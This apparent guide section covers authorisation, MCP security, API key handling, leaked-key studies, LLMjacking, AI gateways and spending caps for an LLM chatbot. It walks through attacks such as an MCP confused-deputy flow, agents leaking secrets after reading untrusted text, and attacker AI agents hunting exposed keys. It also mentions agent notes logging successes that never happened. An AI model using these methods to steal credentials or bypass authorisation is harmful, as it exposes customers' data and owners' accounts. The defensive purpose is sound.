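This use of a secret and its hash is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Someone who intercepts the code in step 3 cannot use it without the secret. The carrier may skip the consent page if the chatbot is part of its own service. Consent in OAuth only means the customer allows a program to have access, and it does not by itself give the carrier a legal basis under the GDPR.

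The access token either contains the limits on its use or lets the order system look them up. The scope lists the permitted actions, so a token might allow reading orders but not issuing refunds. The audience is the service that should accept the token. The expiry is the time after which every service should reject it.

In the carrier's case, the customer's browser already has an access token, but its audience is the chatbot. The application should not forward this token to the order system, because if several services accepted the same token, an attacker who broke into one could access the others in her name. Instead, the application can use token exchange, defined in the internet standard RFC 8693. It sends her token and its own credential to the login service and requests a new token for the order system, one that grants permission to read orders and expires after perhaps five minutes.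 The new token can identify both the customer and the application acting for her, so the order system can log both.

The order system must then check five things: that the carrier's login service issued the access token, that the token has not expired, that its audience is the order system, that its scope covers reading orders, and that the customer it names owns this order. Developers can easily forget the last check, because a token that fails it can still pass the other four. AuthZed, which sells access-control software, points out that scopes cannot determine access to a particular record. Despite its commercial interest, AuthZed is correct, because every customer of the carrier has the same scope.

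Giving each application its own credential does not stop it from handing over someone else's record either. The research institute RAND recommends this control, along with minimum privileges, for AI built into products for outside users. Its tables list the control as a defence against threats including broken authentication and excessive agency, but not against "broken object level authorization", the technical name for handing over someone else's record.

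### Why the check belongs in the order system

It would be much cheaper to write in the system prompt that the model must only discuss orders belonging to the current customer. But an attacker can try as often as the application allows. Suppose the instruction fails once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.999^*n*

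which is about 63% for 1,000 attempts. A script could make that many in an afternoon. OWASP's advice is to put authorisation in the systems that the application calls and not to rely on the model to decide what is allowed.

A check in the application's own code is far better than one in the prompt, but it may not cover every function. The software firm may later add a function for changing delivery dates and forget to check the customer number in it. A check in the order system would cover new functions too, because the order system receives every request.

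User-bound access tokens help less when the user has broad rights. If a depot manager can read every order, an internal assistant using the manager's token can too, and an attacker could misuse that access through a malicious delivery note. The assistant should request a narrower scope than the manager has.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many applications now reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server offers a service's functions to any LLM application that uses MCP, so the software firm would not have to write a separate connector for each client's order system. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

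Authorisation is optional in the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, dated 28 July 2026 (*Authorization*, 2026), so a server that lets everyone in can still comply. A contract that requires only "MCP compliance" therefore does not guarantee authentication, and the carrier's contract should refer specifically to the authorisation rules. Those rules cover servers reached over HTTP. Programs that run on the user's own machine get their credentials from their local environment instead.

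A server that supports authorisation must check that each access token names it as the audience. It must return error 401 if the token is invalid or expired, and error 403 if the token's scope is too narrow. The application must name the target server when it requests a token, send the token in a header with every request, and never put it in a web address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that the application must use PKCE and must stop if the login service doesn't support it. Short token lifetimes are recommended but not required.

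The specification also forbids passthrough. An MCP server may not accept an access token meant for another service or forward the one it received. To call another API, it needs a separate access token from that API's authorisation server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. If the order system accepted the same access token as the MCP server in front of it, a customer could bypass the MCP server's rate limits by sending requests straight to the order system. Requests could also appear in the order system's logs under the wrong source, making an incident harder to investigate.

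The same guidance uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an attack that bypasses a user's consent. Suppose an MCP server connects several AI assistants to the carrier's order system and is registered with the carrier's login service under a single fixed name. A customer approves the server once, and the login service stores a cookie in her browser to record her approval. An attacker registers a program with the MCP server and sends her a link. When she clicks it, the login service finds the cookie and skips the consent page, and the MCP server sends a one-time code to the attacker's web address. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and reads her orders. To prevent this, the MCP server has to ask for her consent separately for each program and send codes only to the exact web address that the program registered.

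The July revision made this attack somewhat less likely by deprecating the method that lets unknown programs register themselves automatically, although servers may still support it for now. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), applications must also compare the login service's identity, where the response includes it, with the one they recorded at the start. This stops a malicious login service from obtaining codes that a legitimate one issued. The revision also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep information between requests, such as a half-finished refund claim, now issues a reference number for it and must not treat that number as proof of identity.

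Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* warns that MCP does not inherently pass the user's identity to the server, so a server with broad rights may act without knowing who made the request. An access token that names the customer solves this problem only if the server implements the optional rules and uses the customer number to decide what to return.

### How many servers lack authentication

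Three measurements from 2026 give very different figures, partly because they counted different things.

| Source | Servers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, May | 7,973 | 40.55% had no authentication, 29.00% used a fixed key or token, 30.45% used OAuth |
| Padilla, July | 414 | 91.8% had no OAuth |
| Aleinikov, December | 8,774 | 53% had no authentication |

The most informative study is Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). They found candidate servers through search engines for internet-connected devices and kept those that answered an MCP greeting correctly. When they manually reviewed 100 of these, they found one false positive.

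The 91.8% in *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) is the share of servers without OAuth, which is not the share open to anyone, because a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%. Some of the remaining difference may come from selection, since Padilla audited 414 of the 640 servers he had confirmed, and servers open to anyone are easier to audit. The 53% is the weakest evidence of the three. It comes from a blog post, *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), which uses data from a directory of MCP servers.

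These figures don't measure how likely a company's server is to expose customer data. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan were gone three days later, which also suggests that many were short-lived experiments. But one open server in Zhou and colleagues' sample gave access to a real customer database. Its owner had meant it for internal use and had forgotten to add authentication, so anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The flaw is recorded as CVE-2025-61510. For the carrier, an internal server accidentally exposed to the internet is a more realistic danger than a deliberately public one.

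Broader risk scores deserve more suspicion than these counts, because it is much easier to establish whether a server answers a request without credentials than whether it is "risky". *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, a signal described in the study as unreliable. Schipper's own scanner put 63% in its lowest risk band.

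### When the older system cannot accept access tokens

User-bound access tokens take a lot of work to build. The software firm has many clients, each with its own login service that has to support token exchange, and every API has to check the tokens it receives. Many older order systems accept only one username and password for all callers, and the companies that wrote them may no longer exist.

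OAuth is also easy to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The sample is not representative, because it included only servers that let unknown programs register themselves, and the researchers could not test those behind strict corporate access controls. Still, a small firm has reason to expect similar flaws in its first attempt.

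The closest substitute is a small checking service in front of the old system. It verifies the customer's access token, takes the customer number from the token and searches only for orders that match both that number and the order number in the tool call. The function offered to the model has no field for a customer number, so the model cannot supply a false one. MCP's guidance recommends a similar pattern for stored data, taking the user's identity from the verified access token and not from anything else the caller sends. Only the checking service should hold the old system's password, and the old system should accept connections only from that service. A bug in the checking service could still expose every order, so its code should be short enough to review line by line.

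If the application reads a database directly, the database may be able to restrict each query to one customer's rows. Alternatively, the application can load the customer's recent orders when the chat starts and give the model's functions access only to that copy. The functions then cannot return another customer's data, although the copy can go out of date during a long conversation.

A service account with narrow permissions is easier to set up but protects less. It might have access to a parcel's status and delivery date but not to names or addresses. Customers could still see the status of each other's parcels, which is tolerable if the public tracking page shows the same information. The easiest solution is to link to the customer's order page, where the website's existing login verifies who they are.

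The carrier needs to check refund requests itself. The payment company recognises the carrier's API key but doesn't know who the carrier's customers are, so it cannot tell whether a payment belongs to the person in the chat. The carrier should keep the key in a refund service that contacts the payment company only after confirming that the signed-in customer owns the order and that the payment reference matches it.

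## How should API keys be stored, restricted and replaced?

The carrier's refund service uses an API key to identify itself to the payment company, and the software firm's server uses another to call the model provider. An API key needs more protection than a customer's access token because it may work for years and usually gives access to far more than one customer's orders. The owner should keep few copies, limit what each key can do, and be able to cancel any key within minutes.

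NIS2 and the GDPR do not mention API keys, but their general duties cover them. A company that published a working key giving access to its customers' records would find it hard to argue that its security was appropriate to the risk. The Implementing Regulation requires the providers it binds, probably including the software firm, to change authentication credentials at the outset, at intervals they choose in advance, and whenever they suspect a compromise. On an ordinary reading, these credentials include API keys. Most other rules about keys are good practice rather than legal requirements.

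### From creation to the running server

An administrator creates the key in the provider's console, using a company account. If a developer creates it from a personal account, the company may be unable to cancel it after the developer leaves. Each application should have its own key, and the test version should have a different key from the live one. The company can then cancel one key without stopping everything else, and the provider's usage figures show which application a leaked key came from. It also helps to keep a register of each key's owner, its purpose and the machines that use it.

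The administrator sets the restrictions at the same time. Providers differ in what they offer, but these would suit the two keys in the example:

| Restriction | Software firm's key for the model provider | Carrier's key for the payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Generate text with one or two named models | Issue refunds, but not change the carrier's own bank account |
| Callers | The chatbot server's network address | The refund service's network address |
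| Data | No stored files and no other projects | Only the account that receives parcel payments |
| Expiry | A few months ahead | A few months ahead |

Neither key should be able to create other keys. Anyone who stole a key with that permission could create a second one and keep using it after the owner cancelled the first.

The administrator then puts the new key straight into a secrets manager, without emailing it to anyone. This service stores secrets in encrypted form, releases them only to authorised people and programs, and records each release. When the chatbot server starts, it proves its identity to the secrets manager and fetches the key.

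Advice differs on how the program should hold the key. *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* (Morag, 2025) recommends environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. They keep the key out of the program's files. In August, Microsoft (2026) advised against keeping model provider keys in environment variables, after an intruder who could run commands on a server read them from the program's environment. An environment variable is much better than a file inside the application, and fetching the key from a secrets manager directly into memory is somewhat better still. An intruder who controls the application can usually request the key from the secrets manager too, so the main gain is that the secrets manager records the request.

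An application should send an API key, like an access token, in a request header and never in a web address, because servers and browsers routinely record web addresses. It should also keep the key out of its own logs.

### Where a key must never go

A browser has to download every script it runs, so any visitor can open the developer tools and read a key in the chat window's code. Anyone can also download a mobile app and unpack it to find a key, and scrambling the code only slows them down. The provider key should therefore stay on the software firm's server. Some payment companies issue "publishable" keys, which are safe to include in web pages because they can start a payment but not refund one.

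Even a private code repository is a poor place for a key. Every developer with access has a copy, often on a laptop, and the repository keeps earlier versions of each file, so a key deleted from the latest version remains in the older ones. The security company CYPFER adds in *A Quiet Shift in How Access Is Leaked* that deleting the key can draw attention to the leak, because the record of changes shows which line the developer removed.

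Container images can also expose keys. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, and is built up in layers. Developers often keep keys in a ".env" file while they work, then copy the whole project folder, including that file, into the image. Deleting the file in a later layer hides it from the running program, but anyone who downloads the image can still read it in the earlier layer. A secret in the build instructions can also be visible in the image's published description.

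Prompts are also unsafe, because outsiders may be able to extract anything in the context. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that a tool which runs Anthropic's Claude Code on GitHub could expose the secrets of automated build jobs when the agent processed untrusted text. An agent can expose a key that is not in the prompt if it can read the files or settings that hold the key. The software firm's own code should therefore attach the key after the model has written its tool call, in a process that the model cannot inspect. For agents that run commands themselves, *AWS Security Digest #260* describes a proxy that gives the agent fake keys, replaces them with real ones in outgoing requests, and records what each request was for.

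### What scans of public code have found

Several teams have searched Docker Hub, a public library of container images, for secrets. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns et al., 2023) examined 337,171 images from Docker Hub and 8,076 private registries, and found secrets in 8.5% of the images. Of the 3,158 API secrets found, 2,920 were for cloud providers' APIs.

AI keys have since become a large part of the problem. Morag scanned images uploaded in November 2025 and found 10,456 that exposed at least one key. Almost 4,000 of the exposed keys were for AI models, more than for any other kind of service. About 42% of the leaking images contained five or more secrets. Some of the secrets belonged to companies that could hardly have known about the leak, because a contractor or employee had published the image from a personal account. One freelancer's images held clients' cloud,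 database and OpenAI keys, which the clients' security tools could not detect. If the carrier hires a freelancer to work on its refund service, it should issue a separate key for the job and cancel it when the job ends.

It is harder to establish how many leaked keys work. Pagani and Ivanov (2026), in *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, chose more than 90,000 Docker Hub accounts where a leak could do serious damage and found 98,816 distinct strings that looked like credentials. They made harmless test calls for the types they could check and confirmed 199 working credentials, 81 of them for OpenAI, Hugging Face or Anthropic. The resulting 0.2% is not a reliable estimate of the share of leaked keys that work, because they could not test every type and more than 50,000 of the strings came from seven files of application data. Still, the gap between strings found and credentials confirmed is a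 good reason to treat Morag's 4,000 as an upper limit on the working AI keys in that scan.

Morag works for Flare, which sells monitoring for exposed secrets, and Pagani and Ivanov work for Binarly, which also sells security products. Both companies benefit from alarming numbers. Binarly's figure of 199 is more persuasive because the company could have advertised a much larger one.

Keys can also leak through Model Context Protocol (MCP) configuration files. GitGuardian, which sells tools that scan for secrets, found 24,008 distinct secrets in these files on public GitHub pages and verified that 2,117 (about 9%) worked. It blames quick-start guides that tell developers to paste credentials into the files.

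Many developers who notice a leak delete the key without cancelling it. Morag found that about a quarter removed the exposed secret within one or two days, but that in most cases the key still worked. The summary of that research says 75% of developers failed to cancel or replace the key. The exact figure is less certain than the pattern, which other evidence supports. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian found 474 leaked keys for GitHub Apps, programs with their own access to repositories, that still worked in September 2026. Some had administrator rights. Only the service that issued a key can make it stop working, so the owner has to cancel it there.

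### How quickly thieves try a stolen key

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* describes decoy servers that a security researcher, writing as hrbrmstr, set up in 2026 with ".env" files that seemed to contain Amazon cloud credentials. On 29 August a machine in Tokyo collected 17 sets of them. Within ten seconds it began the first of 19 attempts to run a model on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted AI models. On 3 September a machine in Brussels did the same with another decoy credential, again after ten seconds. The thief's script also looked for the files where developers' AI tools keep OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

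Every attempt failed because the decoy credentials had no rights. The experiment therefore measured how fast a thief tests a key, but not what a successful thief would do next. It was also small, and hrbrmstr could not tell whether one person or several ran the machines. But even a thief who took much longer than ten seconds would act before a nightly check ran.

In a real intrusion observed by the cloud security company Sysdig in November 2025, an attacker found credentials in publicly readable cloud storage, gained administrator rights over the victim's Amazon account in less than ten minutes, and also misused Bedrock. One motive for such attacks is to run models at someone else's expense. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) shows how large the bill can get.

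Attackers now also use AI agents to search for keys. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers using ARTEX, an open-source AI agent tool for security testing, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. An application uses such a secret to identify itself to a login service, as the software firm's application does when it exchanges one access token for another. With a stolen secret, the attackers' agents could act as the application inside the victims' organisations. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, emphasises the danger to organisations further down the supply chain. The software firm's secret could give attackers access to the systems of every client that trusts its application, so the firm should use a different secret for each client.

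ARTEX mainly speeds up familiar methods. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names several groups that use it for work they were already doing, including attacks on credentials. The defences are therefore familiar too, but organisations have less time to carry them out.

### Credentials that nobody stores

A program running on a cloud platform can often do without an API key. The platform already knows which server it started, so it can vouch for it:

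1. The platform gives the server a signed proof of identity.
2. The server presents the proof to a login service, which checks the signature and looks up what this server may do.
3. The login service issues an access token that lasts for minutes or hours.
4. The server requests a new access token before the old one expires.

Engineers call this a workload credential, because it belongs to a running program rather than a person. Developers never see a secret, so they can't commit one to a repository by mistake. The method works when the service being called accepts these credentials, which is most likely if the model runs on the same cloud platform as the application. In Microsoft's Foundry service, for example, an agent can connect to a gateway with a "managed identity", Microsoft's form of workload credential, instead of an API key (Journey of the Geek, *Microsoft Foundry*).

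The carrier's payment company may accept only API keys. A workload credential is still useful, because the refund service can use it to get the API key from the secrets manager. Otherwise the service would need a password for the secrets manager, and that password would also have to be stored safely.

Short lifetimes also reduce what a theft is worth. If the owner replaces a credential every *T* hours and the theft happens at a random moment, the thief can use it for

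*T* / 2

hours on average. That is 45 days for a key replaced every 90 days, 12 hours for one replaced nightly and seven and a half minutes for one that lasts 15 minutes. Seven and a half minutes is still 45 times as long as the thief in hrbrmstr's experiment needed, so a short lifetime limits the damage without preventing the first misuse.

Replacing credentials doesn't help if the software publishes each new one. Pagani and Ivanov found build systems that copied a temporary credential into every container image and published the image before the credential expired. An attacker watching for new releases could use the credential in the minutes before it expired, and a later scan would find only a credential that no longer worked.

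The larger weakness of a workload credential is that anyone who controls the machine can use it. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes intruders who took over a server and used it to mine cryptocurrency. The server's workload credential also allowed it to call models on Bedrock. A server's access rights therefore need the same restrictions as an API key's.

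### Replacing a key without downtime

Regular replacement limits the harm from leaks that nobody has noticed. It also gives staff practice, which they will need when a key leaks. Most of the difficulty is in making the change while customers are using the chatbot. If the provider allows two working keys at once, the software firm can do it like this:

1. Create a second key with the same restrictions as the first.
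2. Make a test call with it, to confirm that the restrictions allow everything the chatbot needs.
3. Save it in the secrets manager as the current version and keep the old one as the previous version.
4. Let the servers pick up the new key, either by restarting them one at a time or by having them check the secrets manager every few minutes.
5. Watch the provider's usage figures until the old key has no more calls.
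6. Disable the old key, wait a few days, and delete it.

The wait in step 5 must be at least as long as the time between checks plus the longest request. If servers check every five minutes and a long conversation can keep a request open for two minutes, the old key must work for at least seven more minutes. The wait should usually be longer, because a report that runs once a month may also use the key. The register of keys should list that report. Step 6 is there in case it doesn't, because a disabled key can be switched back on in seconds if something breaks, while a deleted key usually can't be restored.

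Some services allow only one key per account. The firm can ask for a second account, or write the application so that it fetches the latest key and retries once when the service rejects its current one. The second option interrupts service for a few seconds, which customers would hardly notice.

How often to replace keys is a matter of judgement. Replacing a key by hand every week invites mistakes and does little to stop thieves who act in seconds. Replacing a key every 90 days is reasonable if only a secrets manager and one server handle it. The firm should also replace keys when someone who could read them leaves.

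### AI gateways

An AI gateway makes much of this easier. Suppose the software firm had five applications that each used three model providers. With a separate key for each combination, it would have to manage 15 keys in five places. A gateway would reduce that to three provider keys in one place, and each application would get a virtual key that works only at the gateway. An administrator can cancel a virtual key without going to the provider, and a thief who steals one from an application doesn't get the provider key.

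The drawback is that an intruder in the gateway can take everything at once. One break-in that Microsoft investigated in 2026 involved LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. The intruder read the provider keys, the gateway's master key, and the database address and password from the program's environment, then used the database address and password to copy the tables that held the virtual keys and more provider settings. If only the provider keys were replaced after such a break-in, the intruder would still have the virtual keys.

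Attackers deliberately look for gateways. On 13 November 2026 Amazon published a report by its chief information security officer, CJ Moses, on criminals who ran campaigns with ARTEX. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon had run decoy servers that imitated hosted language models. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) explains that the attackers' agents used the decoys as real models and so sent Amazon their instructions, tool-call history and notes. In one campaign, the attackers searched the internet for LiteLLM and similar software, took the provider keys, tested them and pooled the ones that worked. They then used the stolen keys to pay for the models that searched for more keys.

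According to Digital Matters, the agents treated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as having little value, presumably because other thieves had already found them or the owners had cancelled them. Old exposed keys should still be cancelled. The 474 working GitHub App keys show that owners often don't do this.

This evidence is a better guide to what the attackers tried than to how often they succeeded. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that the evidence comes from decoys, not from an investigation at a victim's premises. The notes mention hundreds of targets, but AI agents wrote them, and an agent can record a success that never happened.

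Other decoys confirm that exposed gateways attract unwanted requests. For *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, Lenhard (2026) ran 14 decoy model servers, some of them posing as LiteLLM. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and in four weeks the servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Only about 6% of those addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything, and roughly three quarters of all requests only gathered information, such as which models were available. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports attack tools adapted to the internals of particular products, and Sekoia recorded an intruder stealing credentials from a decoy server for building AI agents. The companies behind all three findings sell protection against fraud or intrusion, but request counts are less open to interpretation than estimates of damage.

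Most of the weaknesses in Amazon's report were basic. Digital Matters lists unfinished installations that anyone could claim, management pages without a login, and default administrator passwords, including LiteLLM's default master key. The software firm can fix all of these in an afternoon by finishing the installation, replacing the defaults and putting the management pages on a private network. Only the firm's own applications need to reach the gateway, so it should not be reachable from the public internet.

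Microsoft recommends protecting a gateway as carefully as the organisation's most sensitive stores of secrets. It advises installing updates promptly, keeping provider keys in a managed store, and letting the gateway connect only to the model providers and other services it needs. The connection limit helps even after a break-in, because a thief who reads the keys still has to get them out. Updates also need care, as two releases of LiteLLM contained malicious code designed to collect credentials, according to Trend Micro.

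A firm with one chatbot and one model provider may be better off without a gateway, which would add a server that needs constant patching without reducing the number of keys. A gateway is more useful when several teams use several providers, because without one, copies of the same keys would probably end up on many developers' machines.

### What to do after a leak

A response to a stolen key can start only once somebody notices the theft. An inexpensive way to detect an intruder is a canary, a decoy credential that has no rights and sends an alert when anyone uses it. The software firm could leave one in a ".env" file on its gateway. Hrbrmstr's experiment used canaries from Tracebit. Tracebit's own *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 attacks with a version of ARTEX on a replica of an Amazon cloud account. The agents touched a canary in every attack, and for five of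 the six AI models tested, the median time to the first touch was under five minutes. Tracebit sells canaries and placed these itself, and a real network with fewer of them would probably give a slower warning. A canary also gives no warning if a thief takes only the real key.

Suppose a developer at the software firm discovers on a Friday evening that a container image published two days earlier contains the model provider key. Deleting the image feels urgent, but someone has probably copied it already. A better order is:

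1. **Cancel the key at the provider.** If a replacement takes only a few minutes, the firm can create it first and keep the chatbot running. For a key that can pay out money, it should cancel first and accept the interruption.
2. **Cut off any server that an intruder may have controlled**, but save a copy of it and its logs as evidence.
3. **List every other secret that was in the same place and cancel those too.** This includes database passwords and virtual keys.
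4. **Check what happened between publication and cancellation.** The provider's usage records may show unfamiliar models or addresses. New keys and new user accounts matter most, since they would still work.
5. **Rebuild the affected servers and only then give them new keys.**
6. **Remove the old key from the code and the image**, and add an automatic check that stops developers from saving recognisable keys in a repository.

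If the leak came from an image and nobody broke into a server, steps 2 and 5 fall away.

Otherwise the order matters, as another of Microsoft's cases shows. An intruder modified RAGFlow, a program for searching documents with an LLM, so that it secretly sent out every provider key an administrator entered. The change could survive a restart, and an administrator who responded by entering a new key on the same server would have given it to the intruder.

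Step 3 is easy to leave half done. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the start of a large attack campaign in March 2026 to a minor breach. The victim had replaced only some of its credentials after that breach, and the attackers used the ones that still worked to get back in.

In the example, neither company can cancel all the keys alone. If the leaked image also contained the carrier's payment key, the software firm could discover the leak, but only the carrier could cancel that key. Each company needs a phone number at the other that someone answers outside office hours, and that person needs permission to stop refunds without waiting for a manager. Meanwhile, someone else should check whether the leak has to be reported, because reporting deadlines are short.

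## How can spending be capped without taking the service down?

Until someone cancels a stolen API key, its owner pays for whatever the thief runs. Users who abuse the chatbot or an agent stuck in a loop can also run up a large bill on the software firm's account with the model provider. A spending cap limits the loss in all three cases by blocking further paid calls once spending reaches a set amount, whereas an alert only sends a warning. NIS2 does not name spending caps, but its general duty to manage risk may cover them.

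A spending cap also blocks honest customers once it is reached. The firm therefore needs several smaller limits that stop most problems early, with the provider-level cap as the last resort.

### What one call costs

Model providers usually charge more for the text a model writes (the output) than for the text it receives (the input). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of USD 8 per million input model tokens and USD 40 per million output model tokens, so the cost of a call in dollars is

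(8 × input + 40 × output) / 1,000,000

Output normally includes any reasoning the model writes before its answer, even if the customer never sees it.

The refund for the crushed parcel took three calls and 10,500 model tokens of input. If the model wrote 300 tokens per call, the conversation cost USD 0.12. The loop of 50 calls would have cost USD 6.70. Most of the loop's input was repeated text, which this model can read from a cache for USD 0.20 per million model tokens, so caching could reduce the loop's cost to about USD 1, ignoring any charge for storing the text.

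One loop is harmless, but the same fault often affects many conversations at once. If the payment company's API failed for an afternoon and 500 conversations looped without caching, the firm would pay USD 3,350 instead of USD 60. A refund chatbot could probably use a cheaper model than Fable 5.2, which would lower both figures.

### How fast a thief can spend

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials to run language models at the victim's expense. Google's threat researchers and its incident response business, Mandiant, described a series of cases in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Cloud, 2026). According to their figures, quoted in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), individual incidents cost more than USD 100,000 in a single day, and some organisations lost up to USD 1 million before they cut off the thief.

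One case allows a closer estimate. The thieves made about 500,000 calls within eight hours and left the victim with a bill of almost USD 1 million, according to Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*. If the whole bill came from those calls, then:

- USD 1,000,000 / 500,000 calls = USD 2 a call
- 500,000 calls / 28,800 seconds = about 17 calls a second
- USD 1,000,000 / 8 hours = USD 125,000 an hour

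A security team that took four hours to react would have lost about USD 500,000. At Fable 5.2's prices, a call with 150,000 model tokens of input and 20,000 of output would cost USD 2, about 50 times as much as one of the refund chatbot's calls. The thieves were reselling the access as unlimited AI for USD 60, so their customers had no reason to limit their use.

These are among the worst cases, since companies with small losses don't hire Mandiant. Some coverage also exaggerates the losses. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* puts the possible cost at six digits in six minutes. At USD 125,000 an hour, six minutes cost USD 12,500. The victims were in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region, and The Hacker News lists transportation among their sectors. For the software firm, a bill of USD 1 million would be about a tenth of its yearly turnover.

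### Limits inside the application

The smallest limit applies to a single call. The software firm could cap each call at 20,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so that none costs more than 20 cents. The server should reject longer input before sending it. Tanner (2025), in *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM10*, warns that an application can pay to process an oversized input even if it later cuts the text short.

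Each user also needs a spending limit, set in money rather than messages because one message can trigger many calls. A limit of 50 cents a day would cover four ordinary refund conversations. It would also discourage people from using the chatbot as a free programming assistant, which Google's researchers consider the mildest form of the problem, according to The Hacker News.

Limits per user do little against someone with thousands of accounts. Tanner, who writes for the security testing company StackHawk, gives an invented example of a tutoring service whose free trial attracts thousands of bots and costs it USD 200,000 in two days. Even with a daily limit of 50 cents per account, 2,000 fake accounts could spend USD 1,000 a day. All anonymous visitors should therefore share one budget, and so should all accounts created in the past few days.

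For agents, the useful limit is on the number of steps in a task. If the refund chatbot had to stop after ten calls, the loop would cost USD 0.54 instead of USD 6.70. The application can stop sooner if the model requests the same function with the same arguments three times and gets the same error each time. When one agent can start others, the limit has to cover all the agents' steps in the task combined. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, and at ten steps each, a thousand subagents would make 10,000 calls.

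An AI gateway can set a budget for each virtual key, so a faulty test program can use up its own budget without spending the live chatbot's.

| Limit | Abusive user | Agent in a loop | Thief with the provider key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum input and output per call | Makes each call cheaper | Makes each call cheaper | No effect |
| Budget per user | Stops one account | Stops it eventually | No effect |
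| Steps per task | Little effect | Stops it early | No effect |
| Budget per virtual key at the gateway | Limits the total | Limits the total | No effect |
| Cap at the model provider | Limits the total | Limits the total | Limits the total |

### Reserving money before each call

A budget inside the application or gateway can fail when many calls arrive together. Suppose the chatbot has a daily budget of USD 100 and has spent USD 99 when 40 customers send a message at the same moment. A simple check compares 99 with 100 for each call and lets all 40 through, because it adds each call's cost only after the call has finished. If each call costs the maximum of 20 cents, total spending reaches USD 107.

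An overshoot of USD 7 hardly matters, but it grows with traffic. It can reach roughly

calls per second × seconds until the cost is counted × cost per call

In Antipov's case, if each call took a minute, the overshoot would be about USD 2,000. If the check relied on billing data that arrived ten minutes late, the overshoot would be about USD 21,000.

The solution is to set money aside before the call, much as a hotel blocks a deposit on a guest's card:

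1. Calculate the most the call could cost, from the length of the input, the maximum output and the price.
2. Add this amount to what the application has already spent and reserved. If the total would exceed the cap, refuse the call. Otherwise, record the reservation.
3. Send the call with the maximum output set.
4. When the response arrives with the number of model tokens used, delete the reservation and record the actual cost.

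With USD 1 left, this procedure admits five of the 40 calls and refuses the rest. If those five cost only 4 cents each, spending reaches USD 99.20 and the procedure can admit four more. The application can retry refused calls after a few seconds, so some customers notice only a short delay.

Step 2 has to be one indivisible database operation. Otherwise two servers could both find the last 20 cents free and both reserve them. If a call counts towards both a user's budget and a shared one, the operation must reserve money in both or in neither.

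If a server crashes after sending a call but before recording its cost, the application should keep the amount reserved for that call until it has checked the provider's usage records, because the provider may have charged for it. Each retry needs a new reservation. Every reservation has to cover the most the call could cost, including paid extras such as web searches. A call without an output limit could cost more than the amount reserved, which would make the cap unreliable.

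Some commercial gateways do not reserve money for a call before it runs. Opper, which sells one, lets the call that crosses the limit finish and blocks the next, and warns that spending can end slightly above the limit. The excess is small when calls arrive one at a time, but it could be larger with heavy parallel traffic. A firm can test this by setting a one-dollar cap on a test key and sending a few hundred calls at once.

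If the application reserves the maximum price of each call but the usual call uses a fifth of that amount, it will turn calls away while money is still available, though only near the cap. A realistic output limit reduces this problem.

### Which provider limits block calls

Model providers use "budget" and "limit" both for controls that stop calls and for controls that only send an email. OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Google's *Billing*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* and Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation describe the main controls.

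| Service | Blocks calls | Only warns | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hard limit for the organisation or a project | Spend alert | Short, with a slight overshoot |
| Anthropic | Cap set by the account's tier, or a lower limit set by the customer | A customer's own alerts based on usage data | Usage data usually appear within 5 minutes |
| Google, Gemini API | Cap for the account or a project, or a prepaid balance of zero | No separate control needed | Up to about 10 minutes for project caps |
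| Google Cloud | Spend cap for one service in one project | Alerts-only budget | Caps use fast estimates, but final costs can take over 24 hours |
| Amazon | Bedrock Gateway budgets, and project limits for some customers | AWS Budgets alerts | Budgets data usually arrive 8 to 12 hours apart |

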